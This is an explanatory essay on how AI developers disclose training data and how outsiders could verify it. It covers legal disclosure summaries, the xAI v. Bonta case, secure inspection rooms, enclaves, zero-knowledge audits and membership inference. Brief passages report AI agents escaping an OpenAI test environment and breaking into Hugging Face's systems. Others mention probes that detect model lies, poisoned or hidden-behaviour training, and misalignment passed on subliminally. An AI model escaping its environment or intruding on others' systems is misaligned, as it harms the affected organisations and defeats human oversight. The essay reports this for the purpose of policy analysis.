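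OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the European template, contains more information and covers one model rather than all of them. The training data has more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to respect websites' instructions not to crawl them. The company says it may have used people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to their privacy settings. It also names three earlier models that generated synthetic data for the new one, and says that experienced professionals created examples of office work.

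But OpenAI gives much less information in some fields than their labels call for. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing services. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticks "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and writes about broad partnerships that may include access to non-public archives. It confirms that it obtained private datasets from other third parties, but names none of them.

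The two summaries also give different dates. The California page says OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, while the European form says the collection of crawled data began in about March 2013. Both could be true if someone else crawled the older pages, but neither document explains the difference. A reader can spot this kind of discrepancy without seeing any data, which is a modest argument for having more than one disclosure law.

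Enforcement may have affected the timing of OpenAI's European summaries for two older models. Version 1 of *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and version 1 of *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the Commission's power to fine began.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports its central claim, that training datasets are trade secrets whose value depends on their staying private. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the company's example: if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost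 certainly acquire it, and xAI would do the same in reverse.

In its motion to block enforcement, xAI made three constitutional arguments. It argued that the law violates due process because it is too vague for developers to know what to disclose, that forcing xAI to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property, and that California is compelling it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny to the First Amendment claim, which would require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it.

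California treats the summaries as factual statements about a product, like those on a label, which have to pass a less demanding test. The state argues that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations. It also says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state called transparency "an important governmental interest".

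Others have filed briefs on California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about systems that affect its access to information, and that disclosure laws can reduce this control. Another brief, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something. The state can regulate commercial speech more easily than political speech.

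District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and concluded that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the ruling won't settle whether the law is constitutional.

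The Ninth Circuit could also uphold some disclosure requirements and block others. It recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports. Here, the court might, for example, uphold a requirement to say whether data includes personal information but block a requirement to name sources.

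*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called the law modest on its face, and the summaries published so far support that view. A rival couldn't learn which dataset to buy from the phrase "publicly available data". If summaries this general satisfy the law, xAI's fear for its secrets looks exaggerated, but so does California's claim that the summaries help people choose between products. If the state later insists on named datasets, the summaries will be more useful to authors and researchers, but xAI's argument will be stronger. California's best defence in court is therefore that the law requires only general summaries, although that reading makes the law less effective.

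### Which purposes a description can serve

Shen and colleagues worked out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose people give for data transparency, and how anyone could verify that disclosure. On their scale of disclosure, 1a and 1b are descriptions of the data, 2a is membership queries, 2b is part of the data and 2c is all of it.

| Purpose | Least disclosure | How someone could check it |
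|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data includes citizens' personal information | 1a and 1b | Regulators may need the data, or complaints about leaks |
| Choose products that don't use personal data | 1a | Users can't test this thoroughly |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | 2a | Users can see what a model reveals, but can't rule out that it used their data |
| Be assured of diverse data collection | 1a and 1b | Regulators could use more access, such as membership queries |
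| Be assured of data quality | 1a and 1b | Regulators could inspect the processing code |
| Judge whether to trust predictions about someone like oneself | 1a and 1b | Users could examine samples |
| Be assured that the data is representative | 2b or 2c | No separate method given |
| Be assured of copyright protection | 2a | Someone needs the actual data |
| Be assured that the developer followed copyright and licensing law | 1b | Regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
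| Be assured that the developer followed other companies' terms of use | 1b | Competitors could watermark their models' outputs |
| Be assured that there is no train-test overlap | 1a | A model's behaviour may reveal large omissions |
| Check for particular test questions | 2a | Someone needs the data, though behaviour can give hints |
| Choose products made with fairly paid labour | 1b | Consumers currently can't |
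| Check for forced or child labour | 1b | Regulators could use complaints |

A description of the data is enough for ten of the fourteen purposes. Three of the other four depend on whether a specific item, such as a person's likeness, an author's book or a test question, is in the data, which a general description can't show. The fourth, checking that the data is representative, needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

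No law that Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to answer membership queries. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that an OpenAI representative told California legislators not to impose a similar requirement, under which developers would have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. An illustrator who suspects that Grok trained on a particular drawing can learn at most a type of source and a range of dates from the current summaries.

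The last column weakens the result for the other ten purposes. A developer's statement that it removed all test questions, for example, counts as enough for assurance in the table, but someone who has only that statement must take the developer's word for it. Regulators and other outsiders who can't see the data often have to wait for a complaint from a worker, a supplier or a copyright owner who knows that the description is false.

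Food labels partly inspired the idea of describing AI data, but they also show that such descriptions can be inaccurate and go unchecked. Shen and colleagues report that when American regulators sampled products in 1994, they found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking an AI company's statement about trillions of tokens is harder than measuring the vitamin C in a carton of juice, and the agencies responsible have fewer experts.

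Some purposes depend less on the data than people assume. Shen and colleagues point out that a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model, and that a model trained on unbalanced data can still be fair, because the developer can give more weight to underrepresented groups during training. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring system discriminates may learn more by testing the system than by examining its training data.

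The table also leaves out why the Open Source Initiative designed data information, which was to let a skilled person build an equivalent system. Neither law requires enough information for that. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra might be lawful, but no skilled person could build an equivalent system from it. The Initiative's case for describing data therefore doesn't justify the kind of descriptions that companies now publish.

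### How descriptions change from one release to the next

Many developers of open-weight models also describe their data poorly, though they don't have the same commercial reason for secrecy as companies that sell access to closed models. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation for 41 model releases, or groups of releases, from 17 families. It scored each against 24 requirements from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates AI developers on what they disclose. The requirements cover only pretraining, including its data, computing resources and methods.

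The mean score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19, and the 14 with substantial access to training data and code averaged 16.07. The lowest score in the more open group was 14, and the highest in the open-weight group was 10. Islam and Zaman caution that their method produces some of this gap, because access to data and code helped determine both the groups and the scores.

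Newer releases often disclosed less than older ones. In 24 comparisons between consecutive entries in the same family, scores fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Developers lost credit for 38 disclosures and gained credit for 28. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six entries. For its first Llama model, Meta listed seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For Llama 2, it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available sources, and for Llama 3.1 it gave the shares of four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge.

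A total score can also stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three disclosures, including the breakdown of its data by domain, and lost three others, including the amount of computing used for the final training run. Islam and Zaman carried earlier information forward only if the developer stated in the newer documentation that it still applied. A model could therefore lose a disclosure even if nobody had deleted a document or changed a practice, and one explicit sentence from the developer could have prevented some of these losses.

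None of the 41 entries got credit for external data access or train-test overlap, but the criteria were strict. To get credit for access, the documentation had to name at least one independent organisation with direct access to the data. Pythia and OLMo scored zero on this even though their developers had released their corpora publicly. To get credit for overlap, developers had to report it for every capability test whose results they published. Meta reported overlap for several important tests of Llama 3.1, but not all of them, so it got no credit.

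The audit has other limits. A language model, GPT-5.6, proposed the initial scores, and both authors then checked them all, but the second check started from existing records, so it wasn't independent. The sample also favours models with technical reports and leaves out closed models, for which the Transparency Index is a better source. Orr reports that training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems in the Index's December 2025 edition, especially how developers acquire it and what it contains. Islam and Zaman note improvements in the 2024 edition and renewed declines in the 2025 edition.

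A published corpus still needs a description. All 14 of the more open entries gave enough information for outsiders to obtain the public and purchasable data, which is the part of the Open Source Initiative's standard that Islam and Zaman tested. But none reported the mix of languages in full, and only three reported the mix of domains. A researcher with the data and enough computing power could calculate these figures, while a short table in the documentation would help everyone else.

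Descriptions can also record developers' reasons for their choices, which the data doesn't contain. Orr argues that lists of contents reveal little about why developers included some material and left out other material, and that more detail wouldn't fix this. For example, AI companies don't explain how their crawlers find and prioritise new pages, and these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Someone who downloaded the finished corpus could measure that imbalance, but they would need an account from the developers to learn whether it was intended, overlooked or accepted to save money.

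## The case for inspection under controlled conditions

Readers of a developer's description of its training data have to trust the developer, while publishing the data can expose private records, copyrighted works and trade secrets. People who favour controlled inspection want to avoid both problems by letting outsiders examine the data without receiving a copy. For example, an outsider might learn how many of a newspaper's articles are in the data. Beers and Toner (2025) argue in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that these technologies are now mature enough that companies can't use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access to their AI systems.

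Some methods protect secrets better than others. In a supervised reading room, experts see the data, and a legal agreement forbids them from sharing it. In remote analysis, the experts' program runs on the data, but the experts usually don't see the data themselves. In a cryptographic audit, the developer runs the program and gives outsiders a mathematical proof that the answer is correct.

### How publishers inspected OpenAI's data

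The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train language models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. When they asked which of their works OpenAI had used, the company offered to let them look for themselves. Both sides agreed on rules, which a judge approved as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). An inspection works as follows:

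1. The publishers' lawyers or experts give five days' notice, and everyone who will see the data signs a non-disclosure agreement.
2. They go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure location, show photo identification, sign a log, and leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside.
3. They work on a laptop that can reach the computer holding the data but no unauthorised machines. A file lists the contents and explains how to search them.
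4. They read and search the data. With notice, they can leave programs running overnight or ask OpenAI to install more software.
5. They take notes on a separate computer. The notes may include file names, match scores and numbers of hits, but no text copied from the data.
6. If they need a passage as evidence, they request a print-out. OpenAI has seven business days to supply it or object, and the judge can settle any remaining dispute.

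OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody copies or transmits the data. Under these rules the experts can inspect the data and run their own programs, but they cannot download the data.

The order defined training data as data used to train the relevant models, but OpenAI had offered only the pretraining data for models used in ChatGPT. The court's second *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) set nearly identical rules for post-training data from Microsoft. Anthropic agreed to a similar secure room in a lawsuit by book authors, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025).

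In a joint letter to the judge dated 1 November 2024, the News Plaintiffs and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of why the first weeks of inspection at OpenAI had gone badly. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some software and had shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI said that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches and made hundreds of irrelevant software requests, some for programs that didn't exist. The data amounted to several hundred terabytes of text, and OpenAI said there was no precedent for inspecting anything like it.

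On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) the publishers were using for their searches. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes the erasure as accidental. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. The publishers said that without these they couldn't tell where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. Austin (2024) reports that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month.

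The inspection still produced strong evidence. In 27 person-days of work over about three weeks, the publishers found millions of their works in the training data. They couldn't get a complete count, so they asked the judge to order OpenAI to identify the works it had used for each family of models. OpenAI objected that this would mean answering almost 500 million requests about nearly 20 million works.

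The two sides are still arguing about who should have done the searching. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content several times, and that this came out only when a company witness testified a second time. The public version of the motion redacts most of that testimony. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied by accusing the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting in November for a summary judgment ruling, with 10.8 million works now at issue.

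If the allegation is true, the publishers paid experts to fly across the country to look for things that OpenAI could have found itself. Even if it is false, few authors or researchers could afford an inspection like this, and they would have to sue to get one.

### What European regulators can demand

Regulators in the European Union can ask for information without suing. Article 91 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Evaluators may get access through a programming interface or other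 technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Neither article mentions training data by name. The Commission could argue that it needs the data, or part of it, to check whether a developer's public summary is true, but the developer might dispute that.

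Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, as far as they need it for their work. This includes remote access where appropriate. The Act therefore gives regulators a clearer right to the data behind a recruitment tool than to the data behind a large chatbot. However, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so authorities will probably have little reason to use this power before then.

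### Sending the program to the data

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes free software called PySyft that lets researchers analyse data they can't see. A researcher proposes a question and writes a program to answer it. The data's owner reviews the program and runs it on the data, and the researcher receives only the result.

Beers and Toner describe a 2023 pilot with Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company put data about its videos on a secure server, including titles, tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. It gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the question and the code, and the researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

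In this arrangement, the researcher must trust the owner to run the approved program and return the true result. A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is hardware that runs an agreed program on secret data and proves which program it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running. Outsiders can build the same software from its public source code and check that the fingerprints match. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The system protects users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them, or someone finds a flaw in the software.

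OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute tested a model on biology questions without giving Anthropic the questions or receiving the model. Both were already public in this trial, which used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and five rows of a public dataset.

The November 2026 work by Trask and colleagues used assets that really were secret: Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unused test prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The procedure had five main steps:

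1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special control.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. Each uploads its secret material and its code. A party can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and gives the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

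The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have been too much work, so the evaluators accepted some code they couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't exactly reproduce some of the enclave's software. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would still have had to rely on it.

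None of these pilots examined training data. Dailymotion's data recorded what its algorithm recommended, and the two enclave trials tested models. The same approach should work for training data in principle, since a program that counts documents or searches for names is much simpler than a language model. The amount of data would be a challenge, because the Gemini test used a single graphics processor and OpenAI's data filled hundreds of terabytes. But Trask and colleagues found that computing was no longer the main bottleneck, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

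### ZKAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a cryptographic audit method that doesn't need a trusted chip. It uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a published fingerprint of some data that doesn't reveal the data but stops the developer from changing it undetected. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it.

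An audit has two parts. In the first, the developer proves that the model came from the data:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example.
2. It uses a public source of random numbers to decide the order of training. A developer who chose the order freely could use it to plant hidden behaviour.
3. For each batch of examples, it produces a proof that it updated the model's weights correctly.
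4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second part, the auditor submits a question as a program that can use both the data and the weights. The developer runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights.

Anyone can check one of these proofs in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters in the version tested, the proof for one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The film recommender in the study has about a million parameters, going by its published dimensions.

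The image models trained on between 1,020 and 15,557 pictures of flowers, cars or skin conditions, and the recommender trained on 900,188 film ratings. Training in a form suited to the proofs cost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on the image tasks. For as little as $282, the team could prove the training of an image model that came within 1% of normal accuracy. They also reported the cost of several audits:

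| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank an item lower than it should? | 600 sampled items | $0.42 |
| The same question, answered more precisely | 14,979 sampled items | $10.59 |
| How do recommendations change if the training inputs or settings change? | Film ratings, with two training runs | $8,456 |
| Does any training image closely resemble a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 flower images | $108 |

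Only the last audit searches the training data for particular content, and it cost about 10 cents per image. At that rate, answering one copyright question about the more than one billion images in GPT-6 Astra's training data would cost over $100 million, not including the proof of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect another technique to cut costs by a factor of ten or more, and other questions could cost less to answer, but the method is far from practical for models of that size.

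The method also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't detect poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave. Researchers have since proposed similar proofs for other systems, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning language models. Even so, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers are beginning to prototype proofs of training.

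### Whether the data shown is the data used

All these methods can give a correct answer about the wrong data. A developer could remove every pirated book from a copy of its corpus and put the cleaned copy in the reading room. An enclave would then certify that the agreed program ran and found no pirated books. Shen and colleagues separate two things an outsider needs to know:

- *Precision* is the share of the data shown that the developer really used.
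- *Recall* is the share of the data used that the developer has shown.

If a developer trained on 1,000 documents and shows an auditor only 900 of them, precision is 100% and recall is 90%. If it shows all 1,000 plus 1,000 it never used, recall is 100% and precision is 50%. Low precision can have an innocent explanation. Most of the SwaFlow models, for example, were trained on only about a third of the corpus that their developers had prepared.

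An author who finds her book in the data needs precision, because the book might be in a part that the developer never used. Someone who wants to know that the data contains no medical records needs recall, because the records might be in a part that the developer didn't show. Recall is harder to check because, as Shen and colleagues point out, outsiders can test a model for signs of a missing document only if they know which document to test for.

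In the New York Times case, recall depended mostly on the law. OpenAI could add data if it found more, and the publishers could request any data discovered later. A court can sanction a company that hides evidence, but only if someone discovers the omission.

Technical researchers want stronger evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced a model's weights. They propose two checks that work with most current methods of training large models. In one, the developer commits in advance to its random training seed, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. In the other, the verifier tests whether the developer trained on a particular example by checking whether the model does unusually well on it, as models do on examples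 they have just seen, though the effect soon fades. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack known from earlier research on a related problem.

A verifier can also repeat part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that trains secretly on its own scraped data and then trains again on approved data. To catch this, the verifier asks for copies of the model saved throughout training and a record of the data used between them. It then repeats the steps from one copy to the next and rejects the record if the results differ too much. The first copy must be an untrained model, or the secret training could have happened before the record began. If the verifier repeats only some of the steps, it may miss data hidden in the others, but repeating all of them takes as much computation as training the model. Developers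 may also be reluctant to hand over so many copies of a valuable model.

These methods work better for pretraining than for some later stages. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol from Choi and colleagues doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning. The smaller Apertus model generated its attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, so nobody could have committed to them in advance.

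*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes keeping a record during training. The developer adds entries to a chain that it can't later rewrite, and a verifier can ask whether a given example was part of the training. The method gives full protection only when the verifier has both the training data and the model. With open weights alone, it protects only against a developer that trained on undeclared data, such as test questions. It isn't designed for models that people can use only through a company's servers, and the training data for those models is often secret.

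ZKAudit comes closest to settling both precision and recall for secret data, because its proofs cover every update to the weights, so a developer can't add an extra example without invalidating the proof. However, training may start from a public model that someone else trained, as in the image experiments, and the proofs don't cover that model's data. Users also need to know that their service runs the audited model. Beers and Toner suggest that future systems could stop companies from substituting an unaudited one.

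### Who chooses the questions, and who can repeat the check

In OpenMined's pilots up to 2025, the owner could refuse any question. A company could approve a study of video titles and reject one about pirated books, and the public would see only the approved study. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and suggest legislation as the remedy. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed American law that would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. ZKAudit can answer almost any question that someone can write as a program, but it also can't force a developer to provide an answer. A court or regulator can require one, which is why the New York Times inspection went ahead even though OpenAI was the publishers' opponent.

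Researchers also don't always know what to look for. Someone who reads through a corpus may notice a strange group of documents that no planned search would have found. The experts in OpenAI's reading room could do this, but a researcher who has only mock data can't. Data owners could help by releasing a random sample of the real data, though for medical records even a sample might reveal too much.

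Other people usually can't repeat a controlled inspection. A scientist who doubts the publishers' figures can't enter the room to count again, and even the publishers' own experts must keep their notes confidential. OpenAI let several groups of plaintiffs examine its data, but each group had to bring a lawsuit. An enclave could run the same program again for a second team if the owner agreed and kept the data unchanged.

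ZKAudit does better here because anyone can check the published proof without asking the developer. But the proof shows only that the program ran correctly, and the program may have been a poor choice. In the copyright audit, someone had to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. A photographer who thinks the threshold was too strict can't try a looser one without a new proof from the developer.

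## The case that other kinds of access matter more

Some researchers doubt that outsiders need the training data, whether as a download or in a secure room. They argue that an auditor can test the finished model directly, and that even a full copy of the data may not show what caused a behaviour. Another objection is that an auditor can't tell from the data why the developer chose it.

### Testing the finished model

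In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue that training data would not help an auditor check that a system meets a given standard, because the same data can produce a fair or an unfair hiring system. They would query the finished system instead, much as a crash test shows how safe a car is without anyone taking it apart. They would still give auditors limited access to training data, because the data shows how careful a company was and can help people contest decisions.

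In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what this kind of testing requires. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audits, and varied how much of the model's internal activity a probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and how large it was. They call the queries "data", meaning inputs to the model and its responses, not training data.

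Two of the audits use a score called AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect test scores 100%.

| Audit | Models audited | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
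| Did the developer report the model's real response? | 1,500 small classifiers | AUC rises from about 50% by 19 points | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models | AUC rises by 13 points with one internal layer, and by a point or less with each further layer | AUC rises by 17 points without internal layers, and by 6 with them |

In the fairness audit, the gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them. Detecting lies depended more on seeing inside the model. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers, the probes reached an AUC of 90%, slightly less than the 92% they reached with 100 transcripts and access to one layer.

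The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most access and queries, their average AUC fell from 99% to 67%, and for one kind of lie they did no better than guessing. More access to the model sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

The study supports asking what access each audit needs instead of demanding as much as possible. Goyal and colleagues leave training data to future work, so the study doesn't show that access to a model is more useful than access to its training data.

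Auditors can't count on getting access to the model either. Goyal and colleagues report that after AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

Testing also works better for questions about what a model does than for those about how its developer made it. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company told the truth about what it paid data workers. A model can also memorise a text without repeating it, so an author can't conclude that a developer left their book out of the training data just because the chatbot doesn't recite it.

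### Guessing what was in the data

Membership inference is an attempt to answer the author's question using only the model. It means guessing from the model's behaviour or internals whether an item was in its training data, whereas a membership query is put to the data holder. The guess is based on the idea that a model usually predicts text a little better if it was trained on that text.

The simplest test measures perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. For a text of L tokens, it is the exponential of −(1/L) × the sum of log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Min-K%, a test from 2024, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

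These tests barely work on pretraining data. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) used them to detect which scientific papers were in the training data of Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training data is public. The AUC was 53.4% for perplexity and 54.4% for Min-K%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the papers outside the training data, each test correctly flagged only about 8% of the papers in it. One likely reason is that models train on most pretraining documents only a few times, so each document has little effect on the model.

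Even a weak test can be useful to someone with many documents. Suppose a slightly better test flags 10% of the documents in the training data and 5% of other documents, and an author thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used her book. The test would flag ten of every 100 used books and five of every 100 unused ones. If it flags her book, the chance that the developer used it rises to 10 in 15, or 67%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 49%, and neither result would persuade a court.

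A publisher with 1,000 independent documents can draw a much firmer conclusion. The test should flag about 100 of them if the developer used them all, and about 50 if it used none. If it used none, random variation would typically move the count by about seven in either direction, so chance alone would almost never produce 100 flags.

This calculation depends on the documents being independent. If a thousand news stories repeat the same few press releases, the test may flag many of them together. The 5% rate must also apply to the publisher's own documents. If their style makes them unusually easy to predict, the test might flag 100 that the developer never used.

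Niu and colleagues designed a method that combines weak evidence while limiting false accusations:

1. The auditor splits each document into chunks. For scientific papers, Niu and colleagues used eight chunks of 1,024 tokens.
2. For each chunk, the auditor calculates several scores, such as perplexity, and combines them with a formula fitted to documents whose membership is already known.
3. The auditor compares each chunk with chunks that the model hasn't seen. The p-value is roughly the share of those that look at least as suspicious.
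4. The auditor combines the p-values of a document's J chunks into one score, (1/J) × [cot(πp₁) + … + cot(πp_J)].
5. The auditor compares this score with the scores of other documents known to be outside the training data.
6. For a whole collection, one test checks whether the scores differ from those of unseen documents. Another lists suspicious documents and limits the expected share of false accusations, for example to 10%.

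The cotangent in step 4 keeps one revealing passage from getting lost among ordinary ones. A chunk with a p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with a p-value of 0.01 adds about 32.

On the scientific papers, this method had an AUC of 75.5% and caught 23% of the papers in the training data while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. Averaging the evidence from the chunks gave a slightly higher AUC, 76.0%, so most of the improvement over the older tests probably came from combining several scores. The cotangent formula helped most at a stricter threshold. With wrong flags limited to 1% of unseen papers, the method caught 15.6% of those in the training data, compared with 7.4% for averaging.

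When half the papers in a collection of 100 came from the training data, the method detected a difference every time, but it could identify fewer than 10% of those papers. A publisher might therefore prove that a developer used its archive without being able to identify the specific articles.

Fine-tuning data was easier to detect. For medical questions and answers that a model had been trained on twice, the AUC was 97%, and when the records used for fine-tuning made up half of the collection, the method identified about three quarters of them.

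The method requires the probability of each token, but many closed models return only text. The auditor also needs some documents known to be in the training data and others known to be outside it. Newly written texts can serve as the second group, but they must resemble the documents under investigation. When Niu and colleagues put too many long answers in the comparison group for the medical records, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in one test. They suggest that auditors could get the known examples by working with the developer, so auditors who use membership inference because a developer won't share its data may still have to ask for some of it.

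### When the data doesn't show the cause

Membership inference can at best establish what a model learned from. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not explain the model's behaviour. In an effect they called subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

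1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

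In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also passed traits on through computer code and written reasoning. One of the traits was misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that developers don't want, so the effect could matter beyond animal preferences.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples for each trait. They compared each student with a control student, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without special instructions. The largest reported effect involved politicians. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student of a teacher told to favour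 him did so in about 78%.

Both the panda-loving teacher and the control teacher favoured numbers such as 123 and 678. A simple classifier trained to tell their lists apart had an AUC of 53%, barely better than guessing. An expert reading these lists in a secure room would probably find nothing wrong with them.

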